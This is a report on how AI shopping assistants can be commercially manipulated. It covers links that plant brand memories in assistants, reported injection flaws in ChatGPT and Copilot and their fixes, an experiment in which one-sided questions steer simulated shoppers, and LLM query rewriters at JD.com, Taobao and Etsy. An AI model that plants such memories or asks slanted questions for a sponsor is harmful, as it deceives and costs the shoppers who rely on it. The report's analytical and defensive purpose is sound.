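Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools, including a software package called CiteMET. The package is named after a method that *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* (Yesilyurt, 2025) presented as "SEO for AI memory" (SEO is search engine optimisation). Yesilyurt, a marketer who was losing traffic from Google, also gave away a link generator and a WordPress plugin.

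The post suggests that an online shop could run a campaign of these links just before Black Friday, using newsletters, product pages and QR codes on television. Shoppers' AI assistants would then already have the brand in memory when asked what to buy. Yesilyurt compares the method to building an email list and concedes that few readers may click. The post presents screenshots of traffic from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as results, but includes no comparison, such as traffic to similar pages without the buttons.

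In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, the security writer Schneier (2026) expects this kind of optimisation to become "big business". He may be right, but its spread so far is weak evidence that it works, because adding a free plugin costs a company almost nothing and is worth trying even if the chance of success is small.

### What nobody has measured

For one of these links to change a purchase, a shopper has to click it and the prompt has to reach the model. The assistant must then save the instruction, use it when answering a relevant question, and recommend something different as a result. The shopper then has to follow that recommendation. Microsoft counted prompts, which come before all of these steps. It noted that their effectiveness varied by assistant and changed over time, but it gave no success rates and did not report how many recommendations or purchases changed.

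Microsoft's examples of harm are hypothetical. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because a button they clicked weeks earlier planted a memory in their AI assistant. In another, a small business puts its reserves into cryptocurrency on a biased assistant's advice and goes out of business. Microsoft follows the first example with "This isn't a thought experiment", but it observed attempts to plant such memories and doesn't report any purchase that resulted from one.

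Evidence about clicks is limited. In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons* (2026), Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, gives figures for one large food blog. Readers clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a recipe summary. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one November-to-March period and the next, but the blog had also added written summaries to its pages, among other changes, so the buttons' effect on visits can't be isolated. Markee says there is no evidence that the buttons lead AI systems to cite a site more often.

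Even if every other step worked, a summary button with 745 clicks could reach the AI assistant memories of at most 745 people. That would hardly matter to a maker of cheap vacuum cleaners, but a handful of the right readers could be enough for a supplier of expensive business software.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could open new accounts, click the link in half of them, and ask the same shopping questions in all of them some weeks later. They would need to repeat each question many times because answers usually vary. No test published later in 2026 appears to have done this.

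### Why the assistant takes the text for the user's own

Developers have worked hard to stop web pages and documents from writing to an assistant's memory. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security blog post about attacks from 2024, demonstrates using an uploaded image to write memories, but the same trick failed at first when ChatGPT read the instructions from a web page. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, ChatGPT also uses a separate model for browsing that can't access the user's memories.

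These barriers separate the user's words from everyone else's, but a pre-filled link puts the company's words in the user's message. One defence in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, instructs the model to save something only if the user's own typed query asks for it, and to ignore any such request in an uploaded document. This should help against instructions planted in a document, but a pre-filled link can defeat it because the request then appears in the user's query.

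The prompt's wording doesn't reveal the manipulation either, because people do ask assistants to remember a favourite recipe site or a trusted reviewer. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model, often set only vague criteria for what to save, such as "important information". A note about a reliable source on vacuum cleaners easily meets such criteria.

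The model may be unable to tell where the text came from, but the assistant's website can, because it copied the text out of the link. The website could tell the model this, or block any change to memory until the user confirms it. Confirming would take honest users one extra click, and only when a link's prompt would save something to memory.

### Whether the reader gets to see the prompt

Microsoft describes the links as a one-click attack, and Reflectiz says the prompts run immediately in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tests of individual assistants have produced more mixed results.

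ChatGPT once sent these prompts automatically. The security company Tenable reported this to OpenAI in April 2025 (*OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, 2025). OpenAI announced a fix that month, but Tenable found in May that the problem remained. In July, OpenAI said it had added protections that use a label the browser sends to show whether a request came from another website. Reflectiz's later claim conflicts with this, but Reflectiz doesn't give test results for each assistant, so it is unclear whether the protection failed or Reflectiz described the older behaviour.

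*CoSnitch* (2026), by Varonis, another security company, provides the best evidence on Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot. An ordinary link only filled in the prompt, and the user still had to press Enter. However, Varonis found an undocumented option that made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded. It told Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched the flaw on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack. Varonis also got Copilot to save an outsider's instruction to memory from hidden text on a page Copilot was summarising, so an attacker could change the memory even without a pre-filled prompt.

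Markee's defence of the buttons depends on this pause before sending. He argues that a visible prompt which the user can edit or ignore is more like a bookmark than an attack, and that it affects only that user's assistant. He condemns hidden instructions and wants users to be able to see exactly what a button will send. The bookmark comparison is fair for a button labelled "Remember this site". It's much less convincing for one labelled "Summarize", because the reader has agreed to a summary and may press Enter without reading the whole prompt. Markee's own example of good practice requests a recipe summary and then tells the assistant to associate the blog with expertise in that kind of cooking. If the button's label doesn't mention this second request, readers could still catch it before sending but have little reason to look for it.

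### Filters, memory settings and link searches

Microsoft says Copilot filters prompts for known injection patterns, separates user instructions from outside content, lets users see and control its saved memories, and monitors for new attacks. In multiple cases, previously reported behaviours no longer worked. Microsoft doesn't say how many of those cases involved promotional links, or which protection stopped them.

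Separating instructions from content will probably help least here, for the reason given above. Filtering can catch stock phrases, but a filter strict enough to stop every rewording would also block people who want their assistant to remember a website.

Users can undo the damage if they can see what an assistant has remembered. Microsoft 365 Copilot lets them view saved memories, delete individual entries or turn the feature off. But they first have to suspect something, and Varonis says most users never look. In its Copilot tests, a planted memory had no expiry date and survived a password change. Microsoft also advises users to hover over a button to check the address before clicking, which doesn't work on most phones.

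Microsoft published searches that companies' security teams can run on emails, Teams messages and records of clicked links. The searches look for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". They recognise an assistant by its name in the web domain, so they would miss two of the link formats in Yesilyurt's 2025 post, which open Google's AI Mode and Grok through google.com and x.com. Security teams can easily add those addresses, but people shopping at home depend on the assistant's own protections.

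Researchers could better estimate how common the buttons are by searching Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover 2 to 3 billion web pages. Many of the buttons' prompts are written into the page's code, so researchers could find them there and count how many ask an assistant to remember the seller. Google has already searched the archive for planted instructions, but it looked at the text of pages and not at links to assistants.

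## Shopping assistants that choose which question to ask

A shopping assistant can steer a purchase through the questions it chooses to ask, without adding a company's words to the shopper's message as a pre-filled link does. For example, a shopper might want a quiet vacuum cleaner but type only "a vacuum cleaner under $200". If the platform earns more from a powerful, noisy model, its assistant could ask, "Which matters more to you, suction or cord length?" Most people would probably say suction. That answer would be true, but noise would never come up, and even a ranker that doesn't take the platform's earnings into account may well put the powerful model first.

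In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) tested whether an assistant's choice of question could steer simulated shoppers. A deliberately one-sided question raised the sponsored product's share of choices from 40% to 70%. Merely telling the assistant that the platform would benefit from one product had no effect.

### A ranker that can't see the sponsor

Each of Li's cases had two products, each with a price and a score from 0 to 10 on three features. The simulated shopper had a budget and a hidden set of weights, adding up to 1, for how much each feature mattered. Li defined the value of an affordable product to that shopper as:

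utility = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃)/10 − (price − lower of the two prices)/400

Here *w* stands for the weights and *s* for the scores. A product over budget was worth 0 and buying nothing was worth 0.24, so a shopper who could afford neither product did best by buying neither.

GPT-6 Sol read the product list and wrote one question comparing two features. The shopper answered honestly, according to the hidden weights. In a separate call, the same model read the product list, the original request, the question and the answer, then chose a product or none. This second call didn't identify the sponsored product, so any effect of the sponsorship had to come through the question.

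Li compared three instructions for writing that question. The neutral instruction was to ask about a useful trade-off between the products. The mildly commercial one added that the platform would benefit from one product, but that the model should stay helpful. The one-sided instruction was to compare the sponsored product's strongest feature with a feature on which both products scored the same, and to leave out the rival's strongest feature.

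The main test had 40 cases. Li created five shoppers for each of four categories (chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents) and ran each shopper twice, with a different product sponsored each time. One in five shoppers could afford neither product, which is why the sponsored product won 40% of the neutral cases rather than half. It won 16 of the 32 cases in which the shopper could buy something.

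With the one-sided question, the sponsored product won 28 of the 40 cases and average utility fell by 0.0547 (95% interval 0.029 to 0.083). Utility fell by about 0.18 in each of 12 cases and stayed the same in the other 28. In 16 cases, the one-sided question did no harm because the sponsored product was the best choice anyway.

A better ranker wouldn't have prevented this. Li replaced the LLM with a simple statistical calculation and saw the same 30-point rise. Gemini 3.6 Flash also made the same choice as the original LLM for all 120 saved questions and answers. The shopper's most important need was missing from the conversation, so no ranker could take it into account.

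The mildly commercial instruction changed no choices. In 39 of 40 cases, the model still asked about both features that set the products apart. This is evidence that an assistant can know about a commercial interest without acting on it, although it comes from one model and one wording. It is weaker evidence of what a business might do, because a platform can steer shoppers without giving the assistant any instruction. The query rewriter in *Relevance Matters* learned partly from purchases, and an assistant trained the same way might learn to ask whichever questions lead to the most sales, though Li didn't test that.

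### Two shoppers with the same transcript

Li illustrates the steering with two pairs of headphones scored on three features. The second feature is wearing comfort and the third is battery life, but Li doesn't name the first. Headphones A cost 103 and score 9, 4 and 6, so they are strong on the unnamed feature. Headphones B cost 114 and score 4, 10 and 6.

The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" Two shoppers with very different priorities both truthfully choose comfort, and the statistical ranker gives both B.

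| Shopper | Weights on the three features | Value of A | Value of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68, 0.22, 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 | A |
| Second | 0.22, 0.68, 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 | B |

For the first shopper, A is worth 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760. B is worth 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 11/400 = 0.525, where the 11/400 is subtracted for its higher price. The first shopper therefore has a regret of about 0.24, and the second has none.

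B is a sensible choice given the information the ranker has. Suppose every possible set of weights is equally likely at first. The average weight on each feature is then 1/3, and the products are almost tied, with A at 0.633 and B at 0.639. Once the ranker is told that comfort matters more than battery life, the average weight on comfort rises to 1/2 and the weight on battery life falls to 1/6. The weight on A's best feature stays at 1/3 because nobody asked about it. A's score falls to 0.600 and B's rises to 0.706.

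The trick can also backfire. If a shopper said that battery life mattered more than comfort, the same calculation would put A ahead, 0.667 to 0.573. The assistant therefore has to compare the sponsor's feature with one that few shoppers care about. Li's two headphone shoppers put a weight of only 0.10 on battery life, so it was an easy choice. A large shop could probably find such features in its records of past conversations.

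The two headphone transcripts contain the same question, answer and recommendation, but the advice is right for one shopper and wrong for the other. An auditor can't tell from the transcripts which shopper got the wrong advice. Li could calculate the harm only because the experiment fixed each shopper's weights in advance, and an auditor of a real shop doesn't have those weights.

Transcripts still contain some evidence. Li had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge 20 of the one-sided conversations. It rated all 20 recommendations as consistent with what the shopper had said, even though five had a regret above 0.05. But it marked all 20 conversations as failing to cover the main trade-off between the products. An auditor who compares the question with the product list can therefore notice an omission they would miss by checking only the final answer.

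The omission doesn't prove that anybody paid for it, since an honest assistant can also ask a poor question. Stronger evidence would be a pattern in which the missing feature changes whenever the sponsor does. Li could look for this by changing only the sponsor. An outsider would need to know who the sponsors were and have records of many conversations about the same products.

### A certificate that fell back on the neutral question

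Li also tried a safeguard that certifies a recommendation only when the shopper's answer guarantees that the product is close to the best one. The test finds the recommendation's highest regret under any set of weights that fits the answer, and certifies the recommendation if that regret is at most 0.05.

The headphones fail this test after the one-sided question. A shopper who prefers comfort to battery life might still care only about the first feature, and choosing B would then give a regret of 0.53. Choosing A would give a regret of 0.57 if the shopper cared only about comfort. A neutral question comparing the first feature with comfort gives a much better guarantee. If the shopper picks the first feature, the worst case for A is a shopper who cares equally about those two features and not at all about battery life. B would then be better by only 0.0225, which is small enough to certify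 A.

Across the 40 cases, 34 recommendations received a certificate after a neutral question, compared with 16 after a one-sided one. The test also withheld many good recommendations. Of the 16 cases in which the sponsored product was the best choice, only four received a certificate after the one-sided question.

When a recommendation failed the certificate, the system also asked the neutral question. This reduced average regret to 0.0008, the same as asking the neutral question first, so the certificate added a second question in 60% of cases with no benefit. A platform willing to use the certificate could simply ask the neutral question, and a platform that wanted to steer shoppers would have no reason to adopt it. The certificate also requires the exact utility formula, which Li could write down but no real shopper could supply.

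### How much forty cases can show

Li calls the experiment a stress test and draws no conclusions about real shoppers. It involved no people, unlike the human trials of sponsored conversation. All four categories follow the same pattern, with one product strong on the first feature, another strong on the second, and a tie on the third, so they aren't really separate markets. The 95% interval covers variation within this pattern and doesn't measure how often the pattern occurs in a real shop. No other team has repeated the work, and Li used AI tools for much of the code, evaluation and writing.

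The most important simplification may be that the shopper answers one question and then stops. A real person who wanted a quiet vacuum could reply, "Suction, but it mustn't be loud," and undo the steering. Shoppers who don't yet know what matters to them are less likely to do this, and they also need an assistant's questions most.

The headphone result doesn't depend on the sample, since anyone can check the arithmetic. It shows that one-sided questions can skew a neutral ranker's results, but not how often real assistants ask such questions.

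### Auctioning the question

Advertisers already bid for the keywords people search with. In *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them*, Bhawalkar, Psomas and Wang (2025) work out how advertisers could also bid on the prompt an assistant suggests before it shows an advertisement. All three have positions at Google Research, but they say their paper is theoretical and makes no claims about their employers' plans. They also warn that letting advertisers steer a conversation requires great care.

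In one example, a user asks about running shoes, and the platform can't tell whether the user runs on trails or roads, or whether they are a beginner or experienced. All four combinations are equally likely. One advertiser sells professional trail shoes and values a sale at $50. Its ad leads to a sale with 90% of experienced trail runners, 30% of beginner trail runners and no road runners. The other sells road shoes for beginners and values a sale at $30. Its ad leads to a sale with 80% of beginner road runners, 40% of experienced road runners and no trail runners.

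The platform can suggest one of two prompts, and the user's decision to click it or ignore it reveals something about them.

| Suggested prompt | If the user clicks | If the user doesn't | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am looking for trail running shoes" | Trail ad, worth $30 (1/2 chance) | Road ad, worth $18 (1/2 chance) | $24.00 |
| "I am an experienced trail runner" | Trail ad, worth $45 (1/4 chance) | Road ad, worth $12 (3/4 chance) | $20.25 |

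After a click on the first prompt, the trail ad is worth 60% of $50, or $30, because it succeeds with an average of 60% of trail runners. Bhawalkar and colleagues' preferred auction chooses this prompt because it creates more value for the advertisers. A single Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction covers both the prompt and the ad. Each advertiser pays the amount its presence costs the others, so its best strategy is to bid honestly.

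This outcome is also reasonable for the user, since the broader prompt separates trail runners from road runners. But both advertisers pay nothing, because neither reduces the value the other gets. A platform that cared only about revenue might choose the narrower prompt. In an ordinary second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the broader prompt would still earn nothing. The narrower prompt would earn an average of $3.75, because the trail brand still bids $5 against the road brand when the user ignores the prompt. The platform would make more money while learning less about the user, and beginner trail runners would see an ad for road shoes.

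Bhawalkar and colleagues also examine a simpler design with separate auctions for the prompt and the ad. Advertisers bid on a prompt according to the profit they expect from it after paying for the ad, which can favour useless questions. Their proof uses a case that can be illustrated with 30 types of shopper and 30 advertisers. A question that reveals the shopper's type lets the best-matched advertiser win a sale worth $1, but if a rival would pay 99 cents for the ad, the winner's profit is only one cent. If the question reveals nothing, the ad goes to an advertiser that suits three of the 30 types, with an expected value of about 10 cents and a profit of about three cents. The bids therefore favour the question that reveals nothing, even though the revealing one creates about ten times as much value. With more types of shopper, this gap can grow without limit.

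Even the preferred auction measures only the value to advertisers. The shopper's interests count to the extent that people buy what suits them. That assumption is fair for trail and road shoes but weaker for Li's first headphone buyer. A product whose maker doesn't bid has no influence on which question the platform asks, even if that product would suit the shopper best.

### Where steering by question fits among AI ads

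*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) sorts commercial influence into four tiers. Tier 1 covers mentions of a product, and Tier 2 covers how an answer frames a subject, for example by stressing the advantages of electric cars. Tier 3, behavioural redirection, changes what the user does next, for example through suggested links and follow-up queries. Tier 4 shapes people's preferences over time. Influence is generally harder to detect at higher tiers.

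Li's one-sided question belongs mainly in Tier 3. Qiu and Mei express this tier as a sum over the possible next steps in a conversation:

chance of product *x* = Σ (chance of next step *c′*) × (chance of *x* after *c′*)

Suppose half of headphone buyers are like Li's first shopper and half are like the second. A neutral question sends half to A and half to B. The one-sided question leads everyone to say "comfort", so B's share rises to 100%. The ranker responds to each answer as before, and only the share of shoppers who give that answer has changed. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between a product's chance with and without the intervention. That is 50 points for these headphones, and Li measured 30 points across the 40 cases.

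Qiu and Mei write that, to their knowledge, no formal auction theory treats Tier 3 as its main subject, but Bhawalkar and colleagues had published one five months earlier, at least for suggested prompts. Qiu and Mei's point about attribution is stronger. To know whether a suggestion caused a purchase, someone has to estimate what the shopper would have done without it.

### Who sells questions now

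Amazon has the clearest current example. Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) announced that these prompts would leave open beta in the United States on 25 March 2026, when Amazon would start charging for them per click. Amazon writes the prompts and enrols existing campaigns automatically. Advertisers can pause a prompt, but their list shows only prompts that shoppers have already clicked, so a brand may first learn of a question after a shopper has used it.

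Amazon's announcement doesn't explain how shoppers can recognise a paid prompt. Intentwise, an advertising software company, says an early version had a small "sponsored" notice in grey text. It contrasts an ordinary suggestion, "Which TV features are essential for gaming?", with a sponsored one, "Which Samsung TVs are good for gaming?" *Amazon is Testing Sponsored Ads in Rufus* (Uzunoglu, 2026) gives more direct wording from the free test, including a template for asking why the shopper should choose a particular brand.

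Walmart tested ads in its assistant, Sparky, from September to early November 2025. RetailWire's *Will Ads Be Disruptive or Beneficial to Conversational Commerce?* (2025) describes one possible format as a "sponsored prompt" that returns an answer and a click-to-buy ad. In January 2026, Walmart's advertising arm planned to continue testing, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Rolls Out Agentic Advertiser Assistant*. It isn't clear whether Walmart has since made the format generally available to advertisers or what label it carries.

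Perplexity, an AI search company, announced a test of sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 and promised that its answers "will not be influenced by advertisers", according to TechRound. An advertiser could still benefit without influencing the answer, because it had paid for the question. Perplexity stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025, according to EMARKETER. Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising* reports that the company later phased out its ads because it believed that even labelled placements could damage trust.

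Most other large assistants keep their ads separate from the conversation. Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' own descriptions in May 2026. ChatGPT showed labelled ads below its answers to some users, and Microsoft's Copilot placed ads below its answers with a line explaining their connection to the conversation. Google could place ads above, below or, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, while Anthropic said Claude would stay ad-free. None of these descriptions mentions selling follow-up questions. Google allows something similar on other companies' websites. According to Bhawalkar and colleagues, publishers can consider revenue when choosing which searches to suggest there.

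Unlike Li's one-sided question, Amazon's prompts let the shopper see the brand and decide whether to click. Li tested clarifying questions that an assistant asks during a conversation, which no company is known to sell. Those questions usually name no brand, so a shopper would have little reason to look for a sponsor.

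## Platforms that rewrite queries and earn from the results

Shoppers can see a sponsored question, but they may not see an online store rewrite their request after they send it. The store that rewrites the query usually also earns a commission, a profit margin or an advertising fee from the results. Several stores have published how they train LLMs to rewrite queries, including the formulas that score each rewrite.

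### How JD.com scores a rewrite

*Relevance Matters* describes the rewriter that the Chinese shopping site JD.com has used since August 2025. The rewriter starts as Qwen3-8B, an open model, and is then trained in two stages.

In the first stage, the LLM learns to imitate rewrites that JD.com's older system wrote for millions of past searches. JD.com kept a rewrite only if it returned a product that shoppers had clicked after typing the original query. Each of the roughly 5.6 million examples has a tag of 1 if the rewrite's products are relevant enough to the original query and 0 if they aren't, based on a separate JD.com model's relevance score with a cut-off of 0.2. The LLM learns to write the tag along with the rewrite.

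The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model proposes ten rewrites of a query, a formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The core of the formula is:

score = relevance × new products + clicked products

Relevance again means relevance to the shopper's original query. "New products" is the number of products that only the rewrite finds, divided by the number the original query finds. "Clicked products" awards points for products that earlier shoppers clicked after typing the original query. Each earns 3 points if it is in the top 30% of the rewrite's results, 2 if in the next 40%, and 1 if lower.

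Suppose "quiet vacuum cleaner under $200" finds 100 products. A rewrite finds 80, of which 50 are new, and has a relevance of 0.6. Earlier shoppers clicked two of the 80, one near the top and one near the bottom. The score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 4.3. If the relevance fell to 0.1, the score would still be 4.05, so two clicked products can outweigh poor relevance.

This is less alarming than it looks, because the clicks came from people who had typed the original query. Someone who searched for a quiet vacuum probably clicked on one because it matched what they wanted. JD.com says it wants to increase purchases, but the formula uses clicks as a stand-in and doesn't include orders, prices or revenue.

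Two more factors multiply this score. One rewards rewrites that are short and differ from the original in many characters. JD.com added it to get varied rewrites and discourage long ones, but it also rewards deleting words. Part of this factor is the original's length divided by the rewrite's. For the vacuum request, that ratio is about 2.2 for "vacuum cleaner" and about 0.9 for "low-noise vacuum cleaner under $200", even though the shorter rewrite omits both of the shopper's requirements.

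The other factor is 1 if the model tagged its rewrite correctly and 0 if it didn't, so an irrelevant rewrite keeps its full score if the model labels it irrelevant. The live system later uses the tags to filter out irrelevant rewrites, then keeps the best three and stores them for up to 14 days. This protection depends on the accuracy of the tags, which agreed with human annotators 81.5% of the time.

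JD.com also trained versions of the model on single parts of the formula. The numbers below show how many often-clicked products each version found and how relevant its results were.

| Score used in reinforcement learning | Clicked products found | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| None (first stage only) | 63.74% | 72.32% |
| Clicked products | 64.04% | 74.17% |
| New products | 47.22% | 33.97% |
| Relevance | 34.07% | 84.15% |
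| Full formula | 67.94% | 69.65% |

Training on clicks alone slightly improved relevance, which fits the idea that these clicks partly measure what shoppers wanted. Training on new products alone lowered relevance the most. Adding the factor for short, different rewrites to the core formula cut relevance from 68.98% to 64.16% but raised the share of clicked products found from 62.39% to 70.18%. With the full formula, relevance ended up slightly lower than before reinforcement learning began, a loss JD.com accepted to find more of the products that people click.

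JD.com then compared the new rewriter with its predecessor on 10% of live traffic for seven days. The share of users who bought something rose by 0.181%, and the share who clicked by 0.082%. The value of each visitor to the store rose by 0.106% overall, but by at least 0.24% for each of common, moderately common and rare queries. JD.com doesn't explain this discrepancy. It also gives no margins of error, so gains this small are weak evidence of an improvement.

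### Taobao's separate relevance check

Taobao's *LEAPS* uses a simpler score that leaves out clicks and revenue. Its rewriter produces a set of queries, and the store's search engine returns up to 100 products for the whole set. A second LLM, the verifier, checks each product against the shopper's original request. The score is the number of different products that pass, divided by 100. If two queries find the same 30 suitable vacuums, those vacuums count once, so the rewriter scores higher when its queries cover different parts of the request.

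Taobao's rewriter deliberately drops some requirements. In the request "quiet portable air conditioner", *LEAPS* treats "portable air conditioner" as essential and "quiet" as a softer requirement, because sellers label noise levels inconsistently. Requiring the word "quiet" would exclude quiet machines whose sellers never used it. The rewriter can search without the word, and the verifier then checks sources such as customer reviews and text in product images for evidence that a machine is quiet.

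The second step, verification, made a large difference in an offline test. Human annotators judged 62% of the top 20 products from Taobao's existing search to be relevant. The figure fell to 48% with the rewriter alone and rose to 79% with the rewriter and verifier together.

In a month-long live test in July 2025, clicks per session rose from 0.82 to 1.18 with *LEAPS*, and the share of searches returning at least ten relevant products rose from 77.0% to 91.4%. The best evidence that shoppers benefit comes from an audit of 200 requests that each had several requirements. The first page of results met every requirement in 84% of cases with *LEAPS* and 41% without it.

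The verifier's input also includes a product's sales history and its store's reputation, which could help an established brand pass the check. But its judgments matched those of trained annotators about 95% of the time, and using human judgments instead during training barely changed the rewriter's performance. A popular product that plainly fails the request should therefore seldom pass.

### Etsy's simulated shoppers

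Etsy's approach replaces past clicks with simulated customers. In *OPTAGENT* (Handa, Blincoe and colleagues, 2025), five copies of an LLM searched Etsy with each rewritten query and read the first page of results, excluding ads. The copies used different levels of randomness to vary their reasoning. Each rated every product as irrelevant (−1), partly relevant (0) or fully relevant (1), then chose what to buy.

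A rewrite's score is:

score = 0.5 × relevance of the top ten + 0.4 × relevance of the whole page + 0.1 × purchase value

The purchase value is 1 − e^(−0.02 × amount spent), so it rises more slowly as spending increases. If the amount is in dollars, spending $50 gives 0.63 and spending $200 gives 0.98. The score multiplies this value by 0.1, so the extra $150 adds about 0.035. A drop of about 0.04 in average relevance would cancel that gain, so the purchase term matters mainly when scores are otherwise nearly tied.

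The system starts with five rewrites, keeps the best three, and fills the remaining places by combining or slightly altering queries. It does this for four generations. On 1,000 real Etsy queries, the average score rose about 22%, from 0.610 for the shopper's own words to 0.744. That is only 3.36% better than writing eight rewrites and picking the best, which scored 0.720. A single rewrite with no scoring did worse than the original query, at 0.551.

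The simulated shoppers both selected the winning rewrites and graded them, so some of the improvement may come from learning to score well with these particular models. Their ratings correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.552), but two human annotators agreed with each other about equally well (0.532). Handa and colleagues report no live test, so it is unknown whether real shoppers would have preferred the rewrites.

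The purchase term gained influence as the search continued. Relevance accounted for 97.26% of the improvement in the first generation, and purchase value accounted for 5.87% by the last. For queries about films, television shows and other franchises, purchase value fell for two generations while relevance rose. The two goals can therefore conflict, even when purchase value has only a tenth of the weight.

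### What happens when revenue has more weight

Suppose a store scores each rewrite by adding its relevance to the store's expected revenue in dollars. Expected revenue is the chance of a sale multiplied by what the store earns from it. The example below uses invented figures for a shopper who asked for "a quiet vacuum cleaner under $200".

| Rewrite | Relevance | Expected revenue | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
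| "low-noise vacuum cleaner under $200" | 0.90 | $0.20 | 1.10 |
| "vacuum cleaner under $200" | 0.60 | $0.55 | 1.15 |
| "powerful vacuum cleaner" | 0.40 | $0.80 | **1.20** |

The third rewrite wins, even though it drops both of the shopper's requirements and adds one they never mentioned. The shopper would surely choose the first if they saw all three.

A relevance floor excludes every rewrite below a minimum relevance before scores are compared. A floor of 0.5 removes "powerful vacuum cleaner", but "vacuum cleaner under $200" then wins, and it still leaves out the noise requirement. The low-noise rewrite wins only with a floor above 0.6. A floor of 0.2, the same number as JD.com's cut-off, changes nothing. JD.com calculates relevance differently, so the comparison shows only that having a floor is not enough.

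Giving revenue less weight also works. If each dollar counts for half as much, the three scores become 1.00, 0.875 and 0.80, and the low-noise rewrite scores highest without a floor. But a store can change that weight at any time, and shoppers can't see the change. A floor is easier to audit, as long as someone outside the store can check how the store measures relevance.

None of the three systems above uses this formula. JD.com's score includes clicks but not revenue, Taobao's includes neither, and Etsy's includes a small purchase term in an offline experiment. These examples show that stores can train a rewriter to improve whatever measure they choose. Stores have an obvious incentive to choose sales, but the examples are not evidence that any shopper ended up with a worse product.

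### Why higher sales don't settle the matter

Reported commercial gains are larger for systems that write a search before the shopper types anything. *AIGQ* (2026) creates the suggested searches on Taobao's homepage. In a 30-day live test, orders credited to the suggestions rose by 10.31% and their sales value by 10.68%. These figures are not directly comparable with JD.com's, because they cover only purchases made through the suggestions, while JD.com counted all the users in its test.

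*QueryAgent-R1*, by Sun, Zou and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's international shopping business, writes the single suggestion that appears inside an empty search bar. It searches a catalogue of four million products with a draft query, then refines the query based on the results. Its training rewards suggestions that match what the user searched for and clicked. In a seven-day test on 1% of traffic, sales value rose by 4.9%.

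Higher sales could mean that a store's queries find what people want, or that they lead people towards products that are easier to sell. In the *AIGQ* test, 3.73% more users returned within seven days, which is somewhat reassuring because disappointed customers would presumably return less often. But a week is too short for most people to discover that a vacuum cleaner is too loud and give up on the store.

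A test of harm would need to measure regret or something close to it. Stores could compare return rates with and without rewriting, or ask buyers some weeks later whether the product met the need they originally typed. They could also show a sample of shoppers the best products from both searches, unlabeled, and ask them to choose. None of the reported results for these systems include such a test.

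### Rewriting queries to find more ads

Search companies were rewriting queries for money long before LLMs. Advertisers bid on keywords, and the search engine looks for ads whose keywords match what the user typed. *Simrank++* (2007) explains that many queries attract too few direct bids, so the system looks for other ads that might interest the user. A search for "quiet hoover" could then show ads from companies that bid on "silent vacuum cleaner".

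Platforms that rewrite queries have long aimed for both relevance and revenue. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2019) trained a model at Alibaba to connect each query with related keywords that would bring in high revenue per thousand impressions, labelling the training examples by whether a keyword led to high revenue.

*CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The researchers trained an LLM to write five queries for each request. Each query fetches candidate ads, and the combined pool goes into an auction. They judged each set of queries offline by replaying the auction and adding up the expected revenue from the winning ads.

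Dividing the revenue among the five queries is difficult because their results can overlap. If two queries fetch the same ad, worth 10 units, the pair brings in 10, the same as either query alone. Cheng and colleagues estimate the value of all 31 possible combinations and credit each query with its average contribution, which is 5 each in this example. Replaying every auction during training would be too slow, so they use a faster estimate.

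On requests held back from training, the average auction value rose from 60.32 to 66.70. It fell to 43.30 when all five queries received the same credit, so the gain depended on crediting each query according to its contribution. In a seven-day live test on 10% of traffic, the main measure of advertiser value rose by 3.51%. Neither figure measures whether the ads suited the person searching.

Of the systems described here, *CASI* comes closest to choosing queries for the revenue they bring. But its queries fetch ads, and a search engine can use different queries to find ads and unpaid results. This distinction mattered when a lawyer accused Google of replacing people's searches.

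### The accusation against Google

In October 2023, during the US government's antitrust trial against Google, WIRED published an opinion piece by Megan Gray, a former Federal Trade Commission lawyer and former general counsel of DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine. Gray accused Google of replacing people's queries with ones that "monetize better". In her example, Google secretly changed a search for "children's clothing" to one for "NIKOLAI-brand kidswear". She said this probably happened billions of times a day and that users couldn't opt out.

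Gray based this on a Google slide that she saw briefly on a courtroom screen. Search Engine Roundtable reports that Google's Danny Sullivan answered, "We don't". He said that Google uses keyword matching to find relevant ads and a separate process to find unpaid results, which its advertising systems don't affect. The process for unpaid results does look beyond the user's exact words, for example to correct spelling and recognise synonyms.

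In *Available Evidence Does Not Support the Claim That Google Silently Alters Search*, the technology blog Pixel Envy checked the trial exhibits that were public at the time. The closest match it found to that claim was a presentation whose flowchart includes a "query rewriter". The flowchart describes this component only as interpreting the query and doesn't mention revenue.

Adam Kovacevich then posted the slide online, which Google's press office had sent him at his request. Its title was "Advertisers benefit via closing recall gaps". A recall gap is a relevant search that an advertiser's keywords don't match. Pixel Envy's *Some Followup on the Unfounded Claim Google Replaces Queries for Financial Gain* concludes that the slide was about matching ads to synonyms and related phrases, a feature Google had already documented publicly.

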